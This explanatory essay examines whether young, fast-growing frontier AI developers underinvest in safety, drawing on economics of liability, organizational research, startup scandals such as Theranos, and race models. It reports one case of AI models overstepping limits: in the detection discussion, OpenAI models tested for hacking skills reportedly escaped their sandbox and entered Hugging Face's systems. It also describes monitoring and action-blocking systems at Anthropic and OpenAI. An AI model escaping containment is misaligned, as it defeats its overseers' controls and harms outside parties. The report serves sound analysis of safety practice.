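# Do young, fast-growing AI companies systematically underinvest in safety practice?

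## What counts as underinvestment in safety, and which companies are young

A small group of companies trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of these frontier AI developers are young. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in 2023. Several have grown very quickly, and most are still run by their founders. These companies' models write software and act on computer systems with little supervision, so a mistake in building or securing one can harm people who never bought it.

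People disagree about whether youth itself makes AI companies careless. One view is that startups neglect safety because they lack settled routines, face pressure to grow, and are led by founders whom nobody can overrule. Another blames competition and weak accountability, which affect old companies as much as new ones. A third holds that a company can be an exception if its founders set it up for the sake of safety, as Anthropic's say they did. Testing these claims requires clear definitions of "safety practice", "underinvestment" and "young".

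### What safety practice consists of

Safety practice means the people, computing power ("compute"), time, rules and decision-making authority that a company devotes to preventing harm from its products and operations. It includes inputs, such as the number of staff working on safety, the compute they can use and the weeks a finished model is held while they examine it. It also includes processes, which are what the company reliably does with those inputs. A frontier developer might test each model for dangerous abilities before release, give someone the power to delay a launch, report incidents, monitor its models in use and guard them against theft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's own practice, sorts such processes by stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, behavioral tests and close monitoring once staff use a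 model internally, and safeguards against misuse after public release. Outcomes are the harms and near misses that occur.

More safety spending may not improve a company's practices, better practices may not reduce accidents, and accidents can themselves lead to more spending. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. OpenAI had testers and a sandbox, yet the breach came from the test itself. Partly in response, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and built an expensive new monitoring system. Anyone who ranked developers by safety spending that autumn would have seen heavy spending at a company that had just had a serious incident, and might have wrongly concluded that the spending does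 no good.

A clean record over a few years is also weak evidence of care when the feared harm is rare. If nine developers each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every year, there is about a 64% chance that none will have had one after five years. If the annual risk is 2%, that chance is still about 40%.

### The point where spending should stop

A company underinvests in safety when spending another dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the economists' version of this standard, under which care is efficient when its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit to society. But a company that considers only its own finances counts only the harm it would have to pay for.

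If a safety measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%, it is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to society, which is twice its cost. A company with $1 billion in assets would decline it, because bankruptcy limits the company's loss to $1 billion and the measure therefore saves it only $10 million in expected losses. A company able to pay the full $10 billion would save $100 million in expected losses, so it would buy the measure. The break-even point is $5 billion in assets, since 1% of that equals the measure's $50 million cost.

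Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by *d*, and the company has *A* to lose. Society gains from the measure if *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, but the company gains only if *d* × min(*H*, *A*) is greater than *c*. When *c* is between these two products, a company acting in its own interest won't take the measure, even though society would gain from it.

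Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. But Trout also notes, drawing on the economist Randolph Beard, that safety spending comes at a discount for a company heading for bankruptcy, because it would have lost that money to the victims anyway. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. In the example above, the company still has a 1% chance of ruin after paying for safety, so the expected discount on its $50 million is 1%, or $500,000.

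The cap is now much higher for the largest developers. Trout asked in 2025 whether AI developers could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could. Many of the startups plausibly could not, though Trout thought Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might raise the money. By the time it filed to go public in October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), enough to pay for the $10 billion harm thirteen times over in cash. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November.

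So for a developer of that size, the limit matters only for harms in the trillions, or for smaller ones that destroy the company's value as they happen. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a $5 trillion harm. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves society $50 billion but saves the developer at most $10 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to make that cut if it costs between $10 billion and $50 billion, even though society would benefit. The $1 trillion figure also overstates what the developer could pay, because market value rests on expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any court ruled. In the extreme case, a company that helped cause human extinction would face no plaintiffs.

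Even a company that can pay for the harms it causes may underinvest in safety if it does not expect to be held liable. Trout notes that courts might struggle to attribute harms to any one developer when many AI systems interact. If a company expects to pay for only one in five of the harms it causes, the $100 million saving in the first example shrinks to $20 million, and even the company with the full $10 billion declines the precaution. For today's largest developers, this problem seems more relevant than limited assets, and it does not depend on the company's age. Trout concludes that competition and the economics of research distort the industry more than judgment-proofness does.

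### Too little compared with what

The definition measures underinvestment against the social optimum, which is the hardest benchmark to use because it requires an estimate of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the risk to 51% in the model's baseline. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. The reduction is 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, and experts disagree about the full-speed risk by far more than these amounts.

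A more practical standard is whether a company keeps its own promises. If a developer says it will pause under certain conditions and then doesn't, the shortfall is clear without a theory of expected harm. But a developer can lower this standard by weakening its promises, and one that promised nothing would meet it automatically. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

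The remaining option is to compare a developer with its peers. A researcher can then ask who does more without knowing how much is enough, and the comparison suits a question about young and old companies. But a developer can look good simply because its peers do badly. On the Institute's measure of planning for existential risk, no developer scored above C-. Even if young developers matched old ones, all of them could still be spending far too little.

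### Young, growing, small, private or just new

Saying that young companies *systematically* underinvest in safety means that their youth or fast growth causes them, on average, to take less care. The same developer, with the same products and rivals, would then be expected to take more care if it were ten years older or growing at half the pace. A list of scandals at startups can't show whether this is true, because it leaves out the startups that had no scandal and the old companies that had one.

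Young companies are usually also small, fast-growing and privately held, and they often work with technology that nobody yet understands well. Any of these traits could produce a gap in safety that looks like an effect of age. Small companies have less to lose and fewer specialists. Fast growth brings in many new staff at once, whether the company is young or old. Private companies face fewer disclosure rules. New technology brings unfamiliar hazards, even to a century-old manufacturer.

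The nine developers in the Institute's index show the problem, and the table sets out what is on record about each. Anthropic's figures come from Mowshowitz and from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which cautions that the company's accounting makes its revenue look higher relative to some peers'. OpenAI's figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The figures for xAI and Mistral come from Trout, and those for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come from the companies' own financial reports. These last four companies' figures are old by the standards of this industry.

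| Developer | Founded | Parent company | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | None | Annualized revenue from $9 billion (end of 2025) to $47 billion (late May 2026); third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months |
| OpenAI | 2015 | None | Computing capacity tripling every year |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Alphabet (Google dates from 1998) | No separate figure |
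| Meta | 2004; present AI lab 2025 | None; the lab is a division | No separate figure for the lab |
| Z.ai | 2019 | None | Revenue more than doubled in 2024 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Alibaba Group (1999) | Revenue up 34% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 |
| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX (2002), since February 2026 | 200,000 AI chips in its main data center in early 2025, with 1 million planned |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer set it up | No published accounts |
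| Mistral | 2023 | None | Revenue tripled in 100 days in early 2025 |

A company's age depends on which founding date is used. Google DeepMind is sixteen years old counting from DeepMind's founding, or three counting from its merger with Google Brain, and its parent company is almost thirty. The sensible choice depends on why young companies might be careless. The lab's age matters if they are careless because their routines have not settled, but the parent's age matters if it is because they have little to lose.

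The older companies on the list, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, all belong to rich, diversified, publicly traded groups, so comparing them with the rest compares age, size and ownership at once. Anthropic and xAI are useful because they break this pattern. Anthropic is five years old, enormous and, since November, publicly traded, while xAI is a young lab inside an older company. Because all nine build much the same technology, its novelty can't explain differences between them, but it could explain differences between them and airlines.

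With only nine companies, a correlation between age and safety score would have to exceed about 0.67, which is strong by the standards of social science, to be statistically significant on a conventional test. The AI record can show how particular companies behaved, but industries with thousands of companies provide better evidence of the average effect of youth.

### What developers disclose about safety spending

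The best recent figure covers one week at one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The research and development total excludes compute used to serve customers.

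Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and development, 6% would be a little under $600 million for the quarter. This is a rough ceiling, since customers use much of the capacity.

The 6% figure measures compute, not the share of Anthropic's effort that goes to safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team of fifty people studying a model's behavior may use less compute than one training experiment. Anthropic publishes compute figures partly because outsiders can check them. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company calling compute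 "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

OpenAI's disclosures use the figure of 20% for two different things. In August 2026 the company said that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, which Constantin describes as the riskiest work. OpenAI has not published how much of its activity that work represents. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount was fixed at 2023 levels, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company's compute grew. If compute triples every year, it is 27 times as large after three years, and 20% of the original amount is then about 0.7% of the new total.

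Even less information is available for the other developers. None of the nine appears to publish a regular, audited figure for the share of its staff, money or compute that goes to safety. Often the total is undisclosed too. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its own computing capacity over time, and it is unclear how much of Google's and Meta's vast computing capacity goes to their AI labs. Outsiders therefore rely on proxies. The essay *How much of AI labs research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into safety work and everything else, then estimates how the safety share changes over time. Its method treats a paper in DeepMind's index as equivalent to a post on a rival's front page, which the essay describes as a poor match. It also misses unpublished work, including most security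 work.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor verify it. Until developers do something like this, researchers can't compare safety spending by company age and have to rely on processes and outcomes instead.

### The detection problem

Records of outcomes are also flawed, because they include a violation only if somebody notices and reports it. For example, a young company might commit 100 breaches in a year while an old one of the same size commits 60. If the young company has no compliance department and catches 20% of its breaches, while the old one catches half, the record will list 20 breaches for the young company and 30 for the old one. The more careful company will then appear to have 50% more breaches.

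AI developers differ in this way. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers, according to IT之家. A separate system checks actions before they happen. In August 2026 it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion actions, or roughly one in 47,000. A developer without such a system would have recorded none of them. OpenAI has since let assessors from four outside organizations work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the assessors are good at finding problems, OpenAI's published record will get worse while its conduct stays the same or improves.

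The bias can also make young companies look less safe than they are. Reporters watch a famous startup more closely than a little-known division of an old conglomerate, and a company that doubles in size may get its first inspection just as its problems peak. Because the direction of the bias is uncertain, researchers cannot simply adjust recorded violations up or down for age. The most reliable evidence comes from random inspections or from events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and plane crashes.

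## The view that startups neglect safety because they are new, fast-growing and founder-led

The case against startups is strongest as an argument about how they are organized, because it then applies even to companies whose staff mean well. It has four premises:

1. New organizations lack the settled roles, routines, trust and outside ties that safety work depends on.
2. Fast-growing organizations hire people more quickly than experienced managers can train and supervise them.
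3. Investors who make their money from a few huge successes gain more from speed than they lose from accidents.
4. Founders are usually the people most committed to growth, and they hold enough votes or board seats that nobody can overrule them.

If all four premises are true, a young, fast-growing, founder-led company will on average take less care than it would if it were older, slower-growing or under independent control. But these traits don't always occur together. A new company may grow slowly, and a forty-year-old one may still be run by its founder.

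The management scholars Palmer and Weiss (2021) present much of this argument in *The Unique Vulnerabilities of Entrepreneurial Ventures to Misconduct*. They argue that misconduct at startups is a normal product of how startups work rather than the doing of a few outliers. They write about fraud, harassment and rule-breaking, which overlap with poor safety practice but aren't the same thing.

### New roles, routines and relationships

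In his 1965 chapter *Social structure and organizations*, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase "liability of newness" for the tendency of new organizations to fail more often than old ones. He traced this tendency to four problems, each of which has a counterpart in safety work.

New organizations have to invent jobs and teach people to do them. The blog post *Liability of Newness* quotes Stinchcombe's remark that this has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency", especially in new *types* of organization. A new restaurant can hire a cook who learned food hygiene elsewhere, but a company with a new kind of product may find nobody who has tested one like it for danger. Its staff may not know whether a tester who finds a problem can delay the launch or only report it.

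New organizations also lack routines. Safety depends heavily on routines because people find many hazards only by checking when nothing seems wrong, and without a routine they check only if somebody remembers to.

The staff of a new organization are often strangers to each other. They don't yet know whose warnings to take seriously, or whether they will be fired for admitting a mistake, so news of problems may spread slowly. The organization also has few ties to outsiders, such as regulators, insurers and long-standing customers, who might notice what it has missed.

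Stinchcombe was explaining why organizations fail, though, and a company can fail for lack of customers without hurting anyone. Reliability links his argument to safety. Ruef's (2002) review of this research in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* describes young organizations as lacking reliable performance and the ability to account for their actions. An organization with these faults will plausibly have more accidents, but studies of survival don't test that.

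Even the evidence on survival is mixed. Some studies found that failure rates rise at first, while new companies live off their founders' money and goodwill, and fall only later. In *"The liability of newness" revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) suspected that earlier researchers had missed the most dangerous period by studying only companies that had already registered. Using a survey that screened 31,845 Americans in 2005 to find people just starting a business, they found that early failure was much more common than previous research had suggested. Founders' later actions, such as raising more money and setting up routines, mattered more than most of their starting conditions.

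Ruef, who studied 766 businesses founded between 1945 and 1999, argues that apparent effects of age may reflect differences in resources and in what founders do. Ruef also describes the dangers of being old, which are that organizations accumulate rules and entrenched leaders, or keep strategies that suited an earlier environment. Safety routines can become outdated in the same way.

So newness looks like a problem that a company can partly overcome through experience or hiring. Yang and Aldrich suggest hiring accountants and lawyers, who bring routines with them, and founding the company with people who have worked together before. The problem also seems to be worst in the first months and years, and OpenAI is now nearly eleven years old. Much of the safety work at frontier AI developers is still new, but testing a model for dangerous abilities was as new a job at Google as at OpenAI. If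 newness is the problem, young developers should lag behind old ones mainly in ordinary processes, such as incident reporting and security, and less in tests that every developer had to invent.

### Hiring faster than managers can train

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a company's supply of experienced managers limits how fast it can grow. According to Mahoney's summary in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)* (2009), a management team consists of people with experience of working together, which a company cannot hire from outside. The existing managers have to bring in and train newcomers, which takes time away from their other work. A company that expands faster than its people can gain experience with each other becomes less efficient.

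Suppose training each newcomer takes a tenth of one veteran's time for a year, and nobody leaves. If the company grows by 10% that year, it has one newcomer for every ten veterans, and training takes 1% of the veterans' time. If it doubles in size, training takes 10% of their time, and newcomers make up half the staff by the end of the year. If it triples, training takes 20% of their time, and newcomers make up two-thirds of the staff. A company that won't spare this time has to train its newcomers less well.

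Safety may suffer because it depends on the same experienced employees. The people who can tell that a test result looks wrong are also interviewing candidates, explaining the code and preparing the next launch. But Penrose's conclusion was about efficiency, and a company could respond to the shortage by delaying launches instead of checking products less. Its choice depends on its priorities, which the argument about growth doesn't cover.

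This mechanism depends little on a company's age. It should also affect an old company that doubles its staff, and it should fade as the new staff gain experience. Comparing the same company in years of fast and slow hiring would therefore separate the effect of growth from the effect of youth. Revenue growth is a poor substitute for staff growth here. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, but the strain on its managers depends on how many people it hired.

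### What investors gain from speed

Venture capital (VC) funds buy shares in young companies and expect a few large successes to pay for many failures, so they are uninterested in modest success. Palmer and Weiss retell the story of Jeremy Neuner, who ran a shared-office company called NextSpace and thought $5 million a year in revenue would make money for everyone. Venture capitalists told him that investing in a company like his wasn't worth their time. Charles Duhigg, whose magazine article is the source of the story, writes that some funds encouraged the worst tendencies of self-promoters in the hope that "one lucky wager would more than offset many bad bets".

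A calculation shows why such a fund might oppose a delay for safety. Suppose it owns 20% of a startup that will be worth $10 billion if it wins its market and nothing if it doesn't. The startup can launch now or spend six months on testing. Waiting lowers its chance of winning from 10% to 9%, because a rival may win the market first. Waiting also halves the chance of an accident that would bankrupt the startup and do $20 billion of harm to other people.

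| | Launch now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the market | 10% | 9% |
| Chance of the accident | 2% | 1% |
| Expected value of the fund's shares | $196 million | $178 million |
| Expected harm to other people | $400 million | $200 million |

Waiting costs the fund about $20 million by lowering the chance of winning, and saves it only about $2 million by lowering the chance of an accident. The saving is small because an accident can destroy only the fund's shares, which will probably turn out to be worthless anyway. The chance of an accident from launching now would have to be nearly 11% for the fund to prefer waiting. Society should prefer waiting when that chance is 2%, because waiting spares other people $200 million of expected harm and costs all the owners together $89 million.

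An established company with the same product and enough money to pay for the accident would gain $111 million by waiting. This is the judgment-proof effect again, which depends on a company's assets, not its age. The result also depends heavily on how much a delay lowers the chance of winning. If six months of testing lowered it by less than about a tenth of a percentage point, the fund would also prefer to wait.

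Investors often sit on the boards of the companies they fund, so they could still act as a check, but Palmer and Weiss cite research finding that they don't always monitor founders. Investors plan to sell within a few years and are under pressure to raise the company's valuation in the meantime.

### Founders whom nobody can overrule

A cautious employee, director or investor can slow a company down only if the person in charge has to listen. Founders who own most of the shares largely choose their own boards, and Palmer and Weiss suggest that they may pick directors who lend the company prestige and don't look too closely. At WeWork, an office-rental company, the board consisted almost entirely of venture capitalists, and it disciplined the founder, Adam Neumann, only after the company's planned stock market listing had made his self-dealing public. When the technology is new, even a conscientious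 director may know only what the founder says about it.

Palmer and Weiss also explain why founders might push too hard. Many see the company as an extension of themselves. To raise money, they make bold forecasts, and investors then judge them against those forecasts. A founder who falls behind is under strain and may cut corners to relieve it.

One example given for this view is Elon Musk's 2018 tweet that he was ready to take the carmaker Tesla private at $420 a share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Tesla had no procedures for checking whether his tweets were accurate, and required it to introduce some. But Tesla was fifteen years old and publicly traded at the time, so the case is better evidence about the effects of a powerful leader than about the effects of a company being new.

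Economists who study conflicts between managers and shareholders, however, would expect a founder who owns much of the company to look after its long-term interests better than a hired manager would, because the founder has more to lose. Founder control also protects whatever the founder wants, so impatient investors can't overrule a cautious founder either. The premise about control therefore also requires that most founders with such power use it for growth.

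### When breaking the law is part of the plan

Some startups plan to grow before regulators can stop them. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title term for pursuing a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. The company starts operating where the law is unclear or prohibits what it does, then grows "too big to ban" before regulators act. If they do act, it mobilizes its customers politically.

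Uber, the ride-hailing company, is their main example. Most cities limited the number of taxis and fixed their fares, so the legality of Uber's service was doubtful at best. Early on, it reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from transit regulators in San Francisco, its first city. In France it kept running a service that a new law had made illegal, and paid its drivers' fines. It also cut fares so far that it was sometimes in effect paying people to ride, which won it passengers who would complain if a politician took the service away.

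New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber in 2015. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed them to a petition. City hall received over 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

Barry and Pollman think so many of these companies are startups because a startup has little to lose and its investors already accept that it may fail. An established company has a profitable business that a change in the law, or a reputation for breaking it, might damage. Tesla, for example, got much further than older carmakers in fighting state laws that require manufacturers to sell through dealers. The main exception among established companies is Google, which began developing self-driving cars knowing that states would have to change their laws. Google's founders had kept control through shares with extra votes, so dissatisfied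 investors couldn't make them change course, which suggests that founder control mattered more than the company's age.

Uber's conduct is evidence that it was willing to defy regulators, which would be alarming in a company whose product could kill people. But it isn't direct evidence of underinvestment in safety, because limits on taxi numbers protect taxi owners at least as much as passengers. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that this kind of lawbreaking can offer overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Yishan Wong, a technology investor whom Barry and Pollman quote, advised startups to go ahead in legal gray areas, but made an exception for "morally egregious" conduct such as killing people. It is unclear how far a habit of defying licensing rules carries over to safety rules.

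### How employees came to accept fraud at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2004. She promised a device that could run over a hundred tests on a single drop of blood, but it never worked as promised. The University of St.Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down* (2026) summarizes a study of how employees responded over 15 years. In this grounded process study, Janine Crivelli and three colleagues identified the stages of that response from court testimony, emails, private messages and interviews.

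At first, employees explained the problems away. Because they were building something new, they could see a failed test as an ordinary setback, and a practice that would have shocked them at an established laboratory as a temporary compromise. Holmes controlled much of the information they received and was the main source of the company's sense of purpose. Colleagues assured one another that the workarounds served the mission.

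The workarounds then reached patients. McGinn (2022) relates in *Startup Ethics* that Theranos opened its first testing center in a Walgreens pharmacy in 2013, after repeated delays. Its newest device was still unreliable, so the company used an older one that could perform only one of the four main types of blood test. In 2015 the laboratory's director told a reporter that Theranos offered more than 240 tests but ran only about 80 on finger-prick samples. About a dozen of those used Theranos's own device, and the rest used modified Siemens machines.

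Employees who objected could not get Holmes to act. Ana Arriola, the chief design architect, learned that terminally ill cancer patients were using an early prototype at home, and asked Holmes to pause the study until the device was reliable. Holmes refused, citing demand from drug companies, and told Arriola to consider whether Theranos was the right place for her. Arriola resigned. Later, Tyler Shultz, a junior employee, came to doubt the company's reliability statistics. According to Palmer and Weiss, he raised this with the manager responsible for them and then, because Theranos had no compliance department, with Holmes, who sent him back to the manager.

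Crivelli and colleagues found that employees usually kept reassessing whether to go along with the fraud rather than deciding once. Shultz described how a few minutes with Holmes could restore his motivation, even though he worked with the faulty device every day. Employees had put years of effort and much of their identity into the company, so when something looked wrong they tended to doubt their own judgment first. Intimidation kept many of them quiet for a while, but together with the mounting failures and secrecy, it also destroyed their trust in Holmes. They started to save evidence, resign or report what they had seen only after they lost that trust.

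Shultz took his concerns to state regulators and left. In September 2015 another former employee complained to the federal regulator of laboratories. Its inspectors made a surprise visit that month and found many violations. Theranos voided tens of thousands of test results, and in July 2016 the regulator barred it from running a laboratory. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

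The Theranos case fits the premise about founder control well. McGinn counts only four people with any technical background on the twelve-member board in October 2015, and notes how little they knew about blood testing. The premise about newness fits less well, because Theranos was nine years old when it began testing Walgreens customers, long enough to have set up a compliance department if its leaders had wanted one. The University of Exeter's *Focus on ‘personal virtue’ in Theranos scandal overlooks systems failure* reports an analysis by two leadership scholars, who point to investor pressure, governance decisions and the culture of Silicon Valley as well as Holmes's character.

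### Cases chosen because they failed

The main objection to arguing from Theranos or WeWork is that people write about them because they went wrong. If founders control nine in ten VC-backed startups, about nine in ten startup scandals will involve a controlling founder even if founder control doesn't make scandals more likely.

*Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* draws on court records of ventures that US authorities prosecuted for fraud between 2000 and 2023. It finds that founders' deceptions grew more elaborate as the gap widened between what investors expected and what the company could do. This helps explain how deception escalates. But every founder in the sample was prosecuted, so even a larger collection of such cases couldn't show how many others had an equally wide gap and told the truth about it.

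The detection problem affects such lists too. Palmer and Weiss point out that many startups close before anyone investigates them.

Defenders of the view can reply that its premises don't depend on famous cases. The cases suggest mechanisms, which researchers can test by comparing injury rates at new and old workplaces, or a company's accident record before and after a burst of hiring. Dyck's *Venture Fraud* also makes this kind of comparison for fraud, between newly listed companies that had VC backing and similar ones that did not.

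## The view that competition and weak accountability matter more than company age

Competition and weak laws can lead a company to neglect safety even if it isn't new, fast-growing or founder-led. Rivals gain if it slows down, and the law leaves other people to bear most of the harm it causes. On this view, the whole AI industry spends too little on safety, and replacing every startup with a fifty-year-old company would change little. OpenAI worried about competition early on. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

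### Why two companies would both choose haste

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a hasty company beats a careful one 85% of the time. Each careful company adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for both, and each hasty company adds 10. The table gives a company's expected winnings.

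| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 46 | 13 |
| **Company is hasty** | 73 | 40 |

Two careful companies have a 92% chance of avoiding disaster, so each can expect half of 92, or 46. If only one is hasty, that chance falls to 86%. The hasty company can then expect 85% of 86, or 73, and its rival the remaining 13. Two hasty companies have an 80% chance and can expect 40 each. Each company does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, so in this prisoner's dilemma both choose haste and get 40, though both would have preferred 46.

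Switching to haste also raises the chance of disaster from 8% to 20%. If everyone else would lose 1,000 in a disaster, their expected loss rises by 120, while the two companies together lose only 12.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses similar tables to analyze rivalry between states, cautions that only the order of the payoffs is very meaningful. It also disputes that states face a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the example here, the order stays the same even if the numbers change a lot. Haste benefits a company as long as a hasty company beats a careful one more than about 53% of the time. If it wins 85% of the time, as in the example, haste remains the better choice until each hasty company adds almost 42 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so that two hasty companies would have about an 84% chance of causing one.

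The table doesn't take a company's age into account, but age could matter by affecting how much the company has to lose. Suppose each company also owns other businesses that a disaster would destroy. Rushing would gain it an extra 27 but add 6 percentage points to the risk of losing those businesses, so it would choose caution only if they were worth more than about 450, or 4.5 times the prize. An old conglomerate might well own that much if the prize is one product line, but few companies would if the prize is leadership in AI.

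### How the number of rivals changes the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends this reasoning to any number of competitors. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

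A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is "enmity" in the model. If *e* is 1, a team finds losing as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose safety level *s*, and one considers cutting its level by a small amount *ε*:

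- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*.
- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals make each team less careful because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from a risky win.

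The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public and *e* is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one with an advantage of 0.2 chooses 0.2.

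Adding rivals can make the race safer. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With the importance of skill (*μ*) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it cuts the 60% risk in the table to 20%.

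### What later models revised

The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this usually outweighs the danger when they learn they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

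The finding about the number of rivals has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each company devotes a larger share to speed as more companies enter, and beyond a certain number they race even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

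In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when competing companies stop racing. While the risk is low compared with the profits, each company continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, each wants to stop, but only if the other does too. They cite an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and replied, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the model, stopping depends on how quickly each company can tell that the other has stopped, and on whether it trusts the other to stop at all. If detection is slow enough, both may continue until a disaster occurs.

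Models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals slow down only partially, so one company's restraint does much less than a rule that binds all of them. In Gan's example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then set the companies' sensitivity to competition to match that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that competition is this strong.

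Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model each company still gains as much from going faster.

Competition can lead a company to delay releasing a product so that it can learn from a rival's experience, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition*, although an advantage for the first to market encourages earlier release.

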